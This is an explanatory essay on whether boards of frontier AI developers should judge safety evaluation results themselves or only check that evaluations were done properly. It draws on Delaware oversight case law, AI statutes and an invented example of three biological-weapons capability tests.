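# Should boards judge AI safety evaluation results, or only whether the evaluations were properly done?

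## What are the two roles a board could play?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff run tests, called evaluations, to check whether new models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether they behave dangerously, for example by deceiving users. Executives use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

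There are two views of what a board of directors should do with evaluation results. One is process oversight, in which directors make sure that the company has sound testing procedures, that staff follow them and that bad results lead to action, but leave interpreting the results to specialists. The other is substantive oversight, in which directors work out for themselves what the results mean and whether the company may accept the remaining risk.

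### Boards, managers and committees

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, full-time executives and their staff nearly always run the business under the board's direction. The directors approve major plans, monitor the executives' performance and replace them if necessary. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's own decisions.

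Most directors of a large company are non-executive, meaning they have no other job there. They meet several times a year and learn about the company mainly from its managers. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its corporate governance principles that these directors have access to people such as the head of risk management and be able to get independent advice at the company's expense.

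A board committee is a small group of directors that handles a particular subject for the board. An audit committee oversees the accounts, for instance, and a frontier developer may have a safety committee. Under the Delaware statute, only directors can sit on such a committee, and it can use most of the board's powers. Under the OECD's principles, the full board is still responsible for what its committees decide. A panel of employees that advises the chief executive on safety is not a board committee, whatever its name, because its members work for management.

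### From a test to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Staff put together questions and tasks that stand in for parts of that work and test the model on them. How well the model does depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. They may let it reason step by step, give it software tools, or take the best of several attempts. A model that gets one quick try can look weaker than it is. Human experts or another model then mark the answers to produce a score.

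The developer judges the score against its safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for, which results trigger action and who decides. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for action. Anthropic describes the principle behind its early framework as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a certain level, the company must bring in stricter safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk, such as monitoring users, limiting access, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or running filters that block them. A company can therefore still sell a model above a threshold if the safeguards bring the remaining risk down far enough, and somebody has to decide what "far enough" is.

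Management next uses the scores and safeguards to assign a rating, often a word or two such as "low". The rating, usually with a recommendation, goes into a board paper, which directors read before a meeting. The release decision comes last. At some developers, executives make it themselves and report it to the board afterwards. Much detail is lost in this process, because thousands of answers are reduced to one score, and then a few scores and a page of reasoning to a word.

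For a sense of what a real risk report holds, take Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's current safety framework. It commits Anthropic to a public report every three to six months. Each report has to cover:

- the threats that Anthropic has chosen to assess, and its criteria for choosing them
- evaluation results for every model in scope, and the safeguards around each model, with some discussion of how well they work
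- the remaining risk for each threat, then an overall assessment
- whether the benefits justify the risks, and why
- changes in safeguards since the previous report, and any safety goals that the company missed

The policy describes its thresholds in words. One threshold is giving significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. No test score is equivalent to that, so a person has to judge whether a model's scores mean it has reached the threshold.

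Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is about a hundred pages long, and a table near the front summarizes it with one rating for each of four threats. Automated research and development was rated "very low". Sabotage by the model and the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons were both rated "very low but not negligible", and new kinds of such weapons were rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful goals of its own, from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

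### Five questions

A director who reads such a rating can put five questions to management:

1. Do procedures for testing exist?
2. Did staff follow them?
3. Could the tests have detected the danger?
4. What do the results mean?
5. Is the remaining risk acceptable?

In process oversight, a board checks whether procedures exist and whether staff followed them. A director can do this from documents, dates and interviews without knowing any biology, much as an accountant checks that two people signed each large payment. Companies have long had ways to check this. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that frontier developers should adopt a risk management model common among listed companies. In this model, the teams that build the product are responsible for its risks, separate risk and compliance staff support and challenge them, and an internal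 audit team, independent of senior management, reports to the board on whether the whole arrangement works.

In substantive oversight, a board judges what the results mean and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two careful people can read the same file and disagree. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the February rating of "very low" risk from automated research, with access to some of Anthropic's non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating, and faulted both the rigour of the argument and the reading of some results. An audit of dates and signatures would not have found this. Even people who agree completely on the size of a risk may disagree on whether a company should take it, what benefit would justify it, and who should bear it.

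That leaves the question of whether the tests could have detected the danger. Specialists call this validity, meaning whether a test measures the risk its designers had in mind. People who favour process oversight can treat validity as part of the process, since a board can require someone outside the testing team to sign off each test. Schuett's internal auditors would have a similar task, because their remit covers whether risk management is effective as well as whether it exists. But he concedes that the benefit depends on whether the individuals concerned can spot an ineffective practice. A signature from someone who cannot tell a good test from a bad one gives little assurance. When two experts disagree about a test, a director who wants an answer has to weigh their reasons, which is substantive work.

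The OECD's principles include parts of both roles. They make boards responsible for reviewing risk management policies and procedures, which sounds like process, but the accompanying explanation adds that this involves specifying how much risk, and of what kind, the company is willing to take. Where a company relies on complex risk models, directors should also learn about the models' possible shortcomings. A board could do all of this in general terms once a year without looking at a particular AI model, so the principles don't require directors to judge each release.

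### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer's safety framework requires, before any release, three tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Each test gives a score from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 50, though a real threshold would rarely be a single number. The framework has no rule for combining the three scores.

| Test | Task for the model | Score | How the run went |
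|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer written questions about laboratory problems | 41 | On time, full elicitation |
| B | Plan a long laboratory procedure | 38 | Twelve days late; one attempt and no tools, where the procedure calls for ten attempts with tools |
| C | Coach 24 untrained volunteers through a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work | 57 | On time, full elicitation |

Management takes the average, a little over 45, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The board paper adds that the company's filter stopped 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a trial. It rates the risk "low" and recommends releasing the model the following week. The directors get the table as an appendix.

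A process-minded director starts with test B. She asks why it ran late, who allowed the shortened version, whether that person had the authority to do so, and whether anyone recorded the decision at the time. She also asks when management decided to average the scores. If it decided after seeing them, it may have chosen the method to get the answer people wanted. She requests a written rule for combining scores and a proper run of test B before any release.

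She can do all of this without knowing any biology, and it could well stop the launch. If the second run of test B gives 52 or more, the average reaches the threshold of 50, and the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. If the score rises only to 45, the average is just under 48, which is below the threshold. She then has no further ground for objecting, because staff have now followed the company's procedures.

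A director who judges the results themselves would still worry about the 57 on test C. The three tests cover different kinds of help, so averaging them makes less sense than it would if they were rough measurements of the same ability. A person who wants coaching will get coaching as good as it was in test C, however badly the model does on a written exam. The director may therefore ask why the highest score isn't the one that counts. He might be wrong to press the point, because with only 24 volunteers the 57 could be luck, and a director without training in statistics could easily make too much of it. But somebody has to decide which score counts, and the framework gives no guidance on that.

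He then turns to the filter, which stops 98 requests in 100. A user can try again, though, and if every attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. The true figure could be much lower because the filter may catch the same trick every time, or much higher because a clever user learns from each refusal. He asks which of these management assumed when it wrote "low". To judge whether the risk is acceptable, he also asks how many people a single success could harm and what the company would lose by spending two more months on the filter.

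It is harder to say which director should judge whether test B could have detected the danger. The process-minded director caught the weak run because the written procedure called for ten attempts with tools. If it had called for one attempt without tools, staff would have followed it exactly, the test would have been just as weak, and she would have found only the delay.

Anthropic (2026) still has on its policy page an October 2024 account of how well it had followed the first version of its framework. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, a delay the company said had allowed better elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not rush, and began tracking gaps in elicitation. It also found that each lapse posed minimal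 risk. A director could confirm the lapses from dates and checklists, but judging the risk would require a view of how much ability the missing techniques might have hidden. A director who reviews only process would have to trust the company's finding or ask someone outside it.

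## What do company law and AI rules require directors to judge?

If the company in the invented example released its model and someone used it to hurt many people, the shareholders could sue the directors and argue that the 57 on test C should have stopped the release. In Delaware they would almost certainly lose. The judge would look at whether the directors had made an honest effort to stay informed and whether they had knowingly let the company break the law, not at whether the risk had really been low.

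Delaware law matters here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are Delaware companies. It doesn't cover every frontier developer, since Elon Musk keeps his companies in Nevada and Texas, where shareholders find it harder to sue directors.

### Decisions and expert advice

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis when they made a decision. A shareholder who challenges the decision has to show that at least one of these was missing, for instance because a director stood to gain personally. Otherwise the decision stands, however badly it turned out.

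Directors breach their duties through carelessness only when it is extreme. The standard is "gross negligence", which in company cases has come to mean conduct close to recklessness, as the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do. Shareholders who want money from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty. Bad faith counts as disloyalty, which is why it comes up so often in these cases.

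Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside advisers, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with care.

This provision may be the most useful one in Delaware law for a board that wants to leave evaluation results to specialists. If the head of testing reports that a model falls below the company's threshold for biological weapons, a director who knows no biology can accept that and vote for release. The provision doesn't protect a director who has good reason to think a report is wrong, because she isn't relying on it in good faith. In the invented example, the process-minded director would have much weaker protection if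 she relied on the score from test B after learning that staff had cut the run short.

### The duty to keep watch

Many corporate disasters involve no board decision. A company may sell contaminated food or hide a defect without its directors hearing about it.

Delaware's rules for these cases began with *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that the company has a system for getting important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and set out two ways of breaching it:

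- The directors completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags, meaning warning signs that call for their attention.

In both cases, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and judges have quoted him since.

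Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the shareholders must first show, with specific facts, that the directors can't fairly decide whether the company should sue them. They usually do this by showing that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. At that stage the judge takes the shareholders' factual claims as true, so the best-known rulings against directors rest on allegations that had not been tested at trial.

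For years nearly all of these suits failed at that first step. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In early 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but supposedly none reached the board, as VanHofwegen recounts in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. One allegation, listed by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2019), was that the board had no food safety committee. Managers reported to directors on general operations and decided for themselves whether to include food safety, according to a commentary on JD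 Supra.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to stay informed about an issue that is "mission critical" to the company, as food safety clearly was for an ice-cream maker. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had manuals and commissioned audits. In the court's view, this didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

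A frontier developer could easily end up with Blue Bell's arrangement, in which the board learns about safety only when executives choose to raise it. This would happen if executives decided case by case whether a worrying evaluation result goes to the directors. A standing rule that certain results go to the board on a fixed timetable would prevent this, and directors can adopt such a rule without understanding the tests.

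Boeing's shareholders made both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Zurn let most of the case proceed. The shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had not set up any way to oversee safety before the first crash and had ignored red flags between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) quotes their charge of "turning a blind eye" to a red flag about airplane safety.

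The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and a set of reforms. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board and agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. It also stopped letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair. The shareholders had complained about missing oversight, and part of the remedy was to put people on the board who could understand the engineering.

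### Clovis Oncology and its response rate

Unlike Blue Bell's directors, who allegedly knew too little, the directors of Clovis Oncology, a small drug company, had allegedly seen the numbers. The case is the closest Delaware law comes to a dispute over safety evaluations, because the company departed from the written rules of its own test. The facts come from the complaint, as the judge, Joseph Slights, set them out in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019).

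Clovis had no products on the market. Its best hope was a lung cancer drug, rociletinib (Roci), and the estimated market for that type of drug was $3 billion a year. AstraZeneca was racing to get a rival drug, Tagrisso, approved first. The main measure of success in Roci's clinical trial was its response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully.

Before a trial, a drug company agrees a protocol with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that defines how it will run the trial and what will count as success. Clovis adopted a widely used standard called RECIST. The shareholders read RECIST as counting a response only after a further scan confirms that the tumour has shrunk. Clovis could have adopted another standard, but RECIST helped investors compare its results with competitors', and the company told the public that it was reporting results under RECIST.

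The shareholders alleged that management was also counting patients whose response no second scan had confirmed, and that the board's own papers showed this.

| When | What the board's papers showed | What Clovis told others |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, which managers expected to rise as patients had their second and third scans; then a report that only 80% of unconfirmed responses become confirmed | 58%, on calls with investors and in a press release |
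| Around September 2014 | 63%, partly unconfirmed, next to a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso | A rate similar to Tagrisso's; then 67% in November |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by mid-March, possibly less than 50% | The earlier figures again, in an annual report that the directors signed in February |
| April 2015 | 53.3% in the best group of patients, and as low as 37.1% in others | 59%, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the next day |
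| October to November 2015 | 46%, with the label "(Unconf + Conf)", next to "Confirmed" for Tagrisso | 60%, in a press release |

Clovis used these numbers to raise money. It borrowed $287 million in September 2014 and sold new shares for more than $316 million in July 2015. Every director signed the share prospectus, which reported a response rate of 60 per cent. A week earlier, managers had received the final trial data, which showed a rate of 42 per cent.

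That autumn the FDA asked for more data, and Clovis told the agency that the rate was between 28 and 34 per cent when only confirmed responses were counted. When Clovis published the figure on 16 November 2015, its share price fell by 70 per cent, a loss of more than $1 billion in market value. The company withdrew its application for approval the following May. Clovis, its chief executive and its finance chief later agreed to pay civil penalties to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company settled one investor suit for $142 million.

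The complaint raised other problems besides the response rate. In April 2014 the board learned that 6.2 per cent of patients had suffered a severe form of a heart-rhythm side effect, while Clovis was describing the drug's side effects as manageable. In September 2015 managers identified 238 departures from the trial protocol. Directors learned of several violations in December, after the share price had collapsed.

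Slights found little merit in the claim that Clovis had no oversight system. A board committee was responsible for compliance, including with FDA requirements, and the directors had reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. But he allowed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags to proceed. On the facts alleged, they knew that the protocol used RECIST, and that RECIST, industry practice and FDA guidance all called for confirmed responses. They also knew that managers were reporting something else, and did nothing about it.

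The directors argued that nothing suggested they had understood, or should have understood, such a "highly technical detail", a defence that a board member at a frontier developer might well try. Slights rejected this. The slides had labelled the numbers as unconfirmed, and several directors were experts, including a Harvard professor who had led early trials of new drugs. The company had relied heavily on the response rate when it raised capital. With a product this important, he reasoned, the slides should at least have led the board to ask questions.

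He also refused, at that stage, to let the directors use section 141(e) as a defense. If the complaint's allegations were true, relying on managers for the response rate would have been unreasonable, given what the presentations showed and the pressure to keep up with Tagrisso. Frontier developers are under similar competitive pressure, so their directors could face a similar argument.

The directors disputed the shareholders' reading of RECIST and argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results, but Slights said he couldn't settle this before hearing evidence. He also warned the shareholders that they would have trouble proving that bad oversight had caused the loss, since the drug may simply not have worked. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, read the decision as leaving the *Caremark* standard unchanged, but their law firm had defended Clovis's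 outside directors.

On Slights's view, the directors had to know which patients the protocol allowed staff to count, notice that staff were counting others, and object. They didn't have to work out whether Roci was a good drug. Of the five questions in the invented example, the failure concerned whether staff had followed the procedure. But a director could spot it only by knowing what "unconfirmed" meant and why it mattered. A checklist item for "response rate reported" would have been ticked every quarter.

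Something similar could happen at a frontier developer. Its safety framework might require staff to test a model with software tools and several attempts at each task. The board sees a slide with a score footnoted "no tools", and the company then publishes that score as a result under its framework. A director who read the footnote and stayed silent would have done roughly what the Clovis directors allegedly did.

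The comparison with AI companies has two limits, however. First, Clovis and Blue Bell each depended on one line of business. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description better than Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, although having several businesses didn't protect Boeing's directors in 2021. Second, Slights stressed that the duty is heaviest where outside regulation governs a company's critical operations. FDA regulation backed Clovis's protocol, whereas safety frameworks began as voluntary promises.

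### Business risk and breaking the law

Delaware judges treat breaking the law and taking a business risk very differently. Zurn quotes the line "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued the bank's directors after it lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, claiming that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. Slights quotes its reasoning that directors work with "imperfect information, limited resources, and uncertain future", and that making them pay for wrong decisions would stop them from taking the risks that earn investors a return. Zurn quotes the court's further point that a court looking back can almost never tell whether directors weighed a risk properly.

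She also cites a case closer to AI. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The court said that how much effort to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders is a question of business risk, unless a statute or regulation requires something specific. It added that no Delaware case had made directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though it could imagine an extreme case that might.

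A frontier developer's decision about misuse looks much the same. How many dangerous requests may get past a filter, and whether two more months of work on it would be worthwhile, are questions of business risk unless a law settles them. A Delaware court would probably not hold directors liable for getting those questions wrong if they had thought about them.

Judging risk is still the board's job. The SolarWinds opinion described the evaluation of business risk as "the quintessential board function", and judges leave risk decisions alone because those decisions belong to the board. The board may ask managers to make them and rely on the managers' advice, but the law gives directors no reason to think that the question of acceptable risk lies outside their role. *Citigroup* is about what shareholders can sue over, so anyone who cites it in favour of process oversight has to account for the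 board's responsibility for risk.

Zurn's 2026 decision shows how far the protection reaches. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed bolts from it for a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again. By then Boeing had the board committee that the earlier settlement required, and the committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors had discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. They had seen reports on supplier defects, debris that workers had left inside aircraft, repairs to earlier faulty work, lost tools and incomplete manufacturing records. In October 2023 they had approved investing $100 million in the supplier that built the plane's fuselage.

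After the accident, federal regulators listed 97 alleged breaches at Boeing and the supplier, and accident investigators wrote of "systemic nonconformance issues". Zurn still dismissed the case. She found that directors had not learned from the reports of any continuing violations of law, or of any risk of serious harm to the company that would have obliged them to act. Much of the reporting was unrelated to the causes of the accident. She added that when directors respond to a red flag, courts presume they acted loyally and in good faith, so shareholders can't win merely by showing that a better response was available.

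Clovis's board papers allegedly showed a specific breach of a rule that the directors knew, while Boeing's showed a factory with many problems that managers were working on. Most evaluation news that reaches a frontier developer's board will probably resemble Boeing's, such as reports that staff are improving their elicitation or that engineers are fixing filters that miss some attacks. Under Zurn's approach, directors could receive such reports for years without any of them becoming a red flag.

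### What the AI rules add

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, moves some of these questions from business risk to legal compliance. Its strictest rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

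Under this law, a developer that skips a test required by its framework breaks the law as well as its own promise. The footnote saying "no tools" could therefore be evidence of a legal violation, the kind of red flag that Slights and Zurn both treat as serious. This argument is untested, and it would be weaker where a framework is vague. If a company writes "we will use appropriate elicitation", it is hard to show that it broke its word, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer such phrases. The law requires developers to describe how they assess dangerous abilities, how they use outside evaluators and how they review results before release, but it largely lets them decide what those procedures contain.

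SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report don't receive it. A director who has received a tester's complaint that managers cut an evaluation short can't claim that nobody told them, as Blue Bell's directors could about the listeria.

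New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. It requires companies to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it places its duties mainly on the company, so these statutes apply to the board indirectly, through its general duty to see that the company obeys the law.

The European Union's rules go further into the substance of evaluations. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, and these companies can use a Code of Practice published in 2025 to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that year, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

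The safety and security chapter covers all five questions a director might put to management. A company that signs it must have procedures and follow them, and its evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, which includes being valid. The company must analyse what the results imply about risk, decide whether that risk is acceptable against criteria set beforehand, and hold back a model that fails them. The Code gives directors a narrower role. It expects a board committee or similar independent body to oversee the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk, and to receive assurance that those processes are adequate. It doesn't reserve for directors the decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

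The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with boards more directly than any other rule, but it has the least legal force. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, though it leaves open that its measures may later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

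Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's four layers of control. First, companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks whether these controls work and makes sure staff fix any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

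The committee's job is therefore to see that controls exist and work, and that someone repairs them when they don't. This is a fairly demanding kind of process oversight, because the committee must follow problems through to a remedy. Judging whether the tests could detect a danger falls mainly to the internal team and the external reviewer. The Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, according to Business Standard, so two reviewers could examine similar controls by different methods and reach different conclusions. None of the four layers requires the committee to decide what a result means for a release, or how much remaining risk the company may take.

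### How much do red flags demand?

These rules mostly require process, and a red flag requires directors to engage with the substance only to a limited extent. The Clovis directors allegedly needed to understand one number well enough to see that it broke the rules. After that, they would have met their legal duty by responding in good faith. They could have asked the chief executive for an explanation, ordered a recount or brought in an outside statistician, and no judge would have asked which was best. A board that sees an evaluation run with too little elicitation can likewise respond by ordering a proper run and waiting for the results, without yet forming a view of the model's risk.

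Whether something is a red flag also depends on who is looking at it. Only someone who knows why averaging the three scores makes little sense would recognize the 57 on test C, listed in an appendix, as a warning. Slights wrote that warnings matter when they are visible to a careful observer, and that a careful observer watches the company's mission-critical issues. He also relied partly on the Clovis directors' expertise to infer what they knew. So a board with more experts might find it harder to say that it had missed a warning.

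The other cases suggest that having biologists or security researchers on its board makes a frontier developer legally safer, although a cautious lawyer might conclude the opposite. Blue Bell's directors got into trouble because they had no system to inform them about food safety. By 2022, Boeing's safety committee consisted of independent directors with extensive relevant experience. They read about defects at meeting after meeting, and they defeated the second lawsuit. Directors run a legal risk when they know of a violation and do nothing, but none of these rulings penalizes them for understanding an issue and dealing with it.

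External reviewers could make directors judge the substance of evaluations more than the courts have so far. Clovis's shareholders used their right to inspect company records to obtain about 3,000 pages, and built much of their case on the board's own slides. If the Accord's signatories keep to it, their committees will receive reviewers' reports as well as management's, and both will be in the company's records. Suppose a reviewer writes that a test for help with biological weapons would miss most of the dangerous cases, while the head of testing writes that the test is sound. Section 141(e) allows directors to rely on either expert, but they can't rely on both. A third opinion might well settle the matter, but if it doesn't, the directors have to decide whose reasons are better before they vote on the release.

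## What is the case for checking only the process?

Directors have a rule of thumb, "noses in, fingers out", which means that they should ask about anything but leave running the company to management. Peter Gleason, who heads the US National Association of Corporate Directors, told Bryant (2025), in *Building the Governance Muscle*, "You're not there to operate", because the company already pays a team to do that. Sickles, in *Rethinking NIFO*, gives the meaning as "management does, the board assures". The rule is decades old. Berkonomics' *To directors and advisors* reports that its writer first heard it more than 25 years ago at a seminar for the board of a non-profit college.

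The rule that directors should keep their "noses in, fingers out" is as much about manners as anything, and it doesn't settle what a director should do about an evaluation score of 57. Asking how staff got the score is clearly allowed. Stopping the release looks like interference, but refusing management's proposals is one of the main things boards are for. Perkins Coie's *How to Handle Overeager Directors Who Want to Micromanage* (2023) repeats the rule and then concedes that reality is more nuanced. Basinger's *All hands needed on the governance deck, and noses, too* (2013) objects to the idea of a clear line between governing and managing. People who favour checking only the process therefore need better reasons than this rule.

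### Hours and expertise

The most familiar reason is that interpreting an evaluation takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time, and non-executive directors have little of either. They should therefore check how the company got its result and leave the interpretation to people who have both.

Schuett supports the argument's point about directors. He writes that because directors work part-time, they rely on executives, who may tell the board what it wants to hear. This is one reason he wants internal auditors to tell the board how far it can trust management's risk reports.

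Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, gives some idea of how much time directors spend on board work. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the board normally met five times a year. Committee and full board meetings each lasted one to two hours, and directors said they spent between two hours and two days preparing for each one. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's hundred-page risk report would take over three hours to read, before the reader had checked anything. New reports also come often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or more than three releases a year.

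Gomez and colleagues also compare what auditors can examine at a frontier developer. An audit of the model, such as a check on whether its dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour, needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks. An audit of governance, such as who can approve a release or override a warning, needs ordinary audit skills and stays valid for longer, so it suits a board that meets five times a year. But they also find that model audits give the strongest direct signal about dangerous abilities, and that combining several kinds of audit is most resilient.

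The best answer to the calendar argument is that it assumes the board can't change. A company can appoint directors who know biology or computer security, pay them for forty days a year instead of ten, and give them their own staff. Douglas (1934), in *Directors Who Do Not Direct*, described a popular view that directors too busy to direct should answer to the public for their neglect. On that view, a director can't use lack of time as an excuse.

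Process oversight also saves less time than it seems to, because someone has to read the assurance reports. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which compliance staff, internal auditors and outside reviewers all report separately to a board that can't absorb all the information.

### Would directors do worse than the experts?

Gleason thinks the best directors are willing to admit that they may not be the expert. The argument built on this is that specialists are usually right and directors can't reliably tell when specialists are wrong, so directors who overrule them will add more mistakes than they remove. Neither Gleason nor Perkins Coie offers data for this, only experience of boardrooms, but the logic is sound within its limits.

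Directors who have some skill at spotting wrong ratings can still make the results worse by overruling specialists. Suppose a developer's specialists rate 100 models and get 10 wrong. The directors read the same files and disagree with 20 of the ratings, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 14 of the 90 right ones. They object to 60 per cent of the wrong ratings and only about 16 per cent of the right ones. But if they overrule the specialists every time they disagree, they correct 6 mistakes and make 14 new ones, so the company ends up with 18 wrong ratings instead of 10.

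The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they aren't. Suppose that the 10 wrong ratings all called a dangerous model safe, and that overruling a rating only delays the release for more tests. Then the directors have held back 6 dangerous models and caused 14 needless delays. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless delay (14 divided by 6). For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio is surely far higher. Directors who can only add caution can therefore be useful even when they know much less than the staff. Letting directors overrule a warning and release a model is much harder to defend.

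The argument also depends on the specialists' mistakes being honest. Schuett points out that the people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it, and have strong incentives to release it quickly. They may play down a worrying result without noticing. Directors would then have an advantage over them because they have less to gain from a quick release.

### Holding management to account

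Another argument is about the board's power over executives:

1. A board controls executives mainly by judging their work and replacing them if it is poor.
2. People seldom judge their own decisions severely.
3. If a board decides that a model's risk is acceptable, the decision becomes the board's own.

If the model then does harm, the board can't fairly judge the executives who recommended releasing it.

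The first premise is standard doctrine. Millstein, a New York corporate lawyer, wrote in *The Business Lawyer* that board oversight is what holds managers accountable to shareholders' interests. Auditors take the second premise for granted, which is why the Senate subcommittee wanted to bar outside auditors from auditing their own work. Enron's directors illustrate it too. They had allowed the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to run partnerships that did business with Enron. After the bankruptcy, most of the directors the subcommittee interviewed still defended their approval and said they would support a similar arrangement elsewhere with proper controls.

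The third premise is the doubtful one. Boards often approve big acquisitions, and when one goes wrong they can still dismiss the chief executive who proposed it. They judge the quality of the proposal, including what it left out and which assumptions turned out to be careless. To judge a safety rating the same way, directors must have understood what management meant by "low".

A board that never judges the ratings themselves can blame an executive after a disaster, but beforehand it can't tell a good rating from a bad one that hasn't yet caused trouble. An executive who rated ten models "low" risk for poor reasons, and was lucky with all ten, would have an excellent record.

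### Records, and rules written in advance

Outsiders can see whether a test has a date and a signature, but not how carefully a director thought about a risk. This makes it easy for a regulator, court or investor to check a company that follows written procedures. The internal auditors Schuett proposes would use the same sort of evidence. They would review documents, attend meetings and interview staff to see whether a developer was following its safety framework or only ticking boxes.

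The Senate inquiry into Enron shows how much outsiders can learn from records. Investigators reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents and worked out what directors had seen, for how long, and what they had asked. They also found that a signature did not mean a deal had been fully reviewed. Before Enron dealt with Fastow's partnerships, senior executives were supposed to sign a form approving the transaction. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer did sign, but both looked only at narrow questions of procedure or risk, and neither considered whether the deals were fair to Enron. Directors who judge a risk can also write down their reasons. Outsiders can check those reasons, though less easily than dates, as METR did when it criticized Anthropic's rating for automated research.

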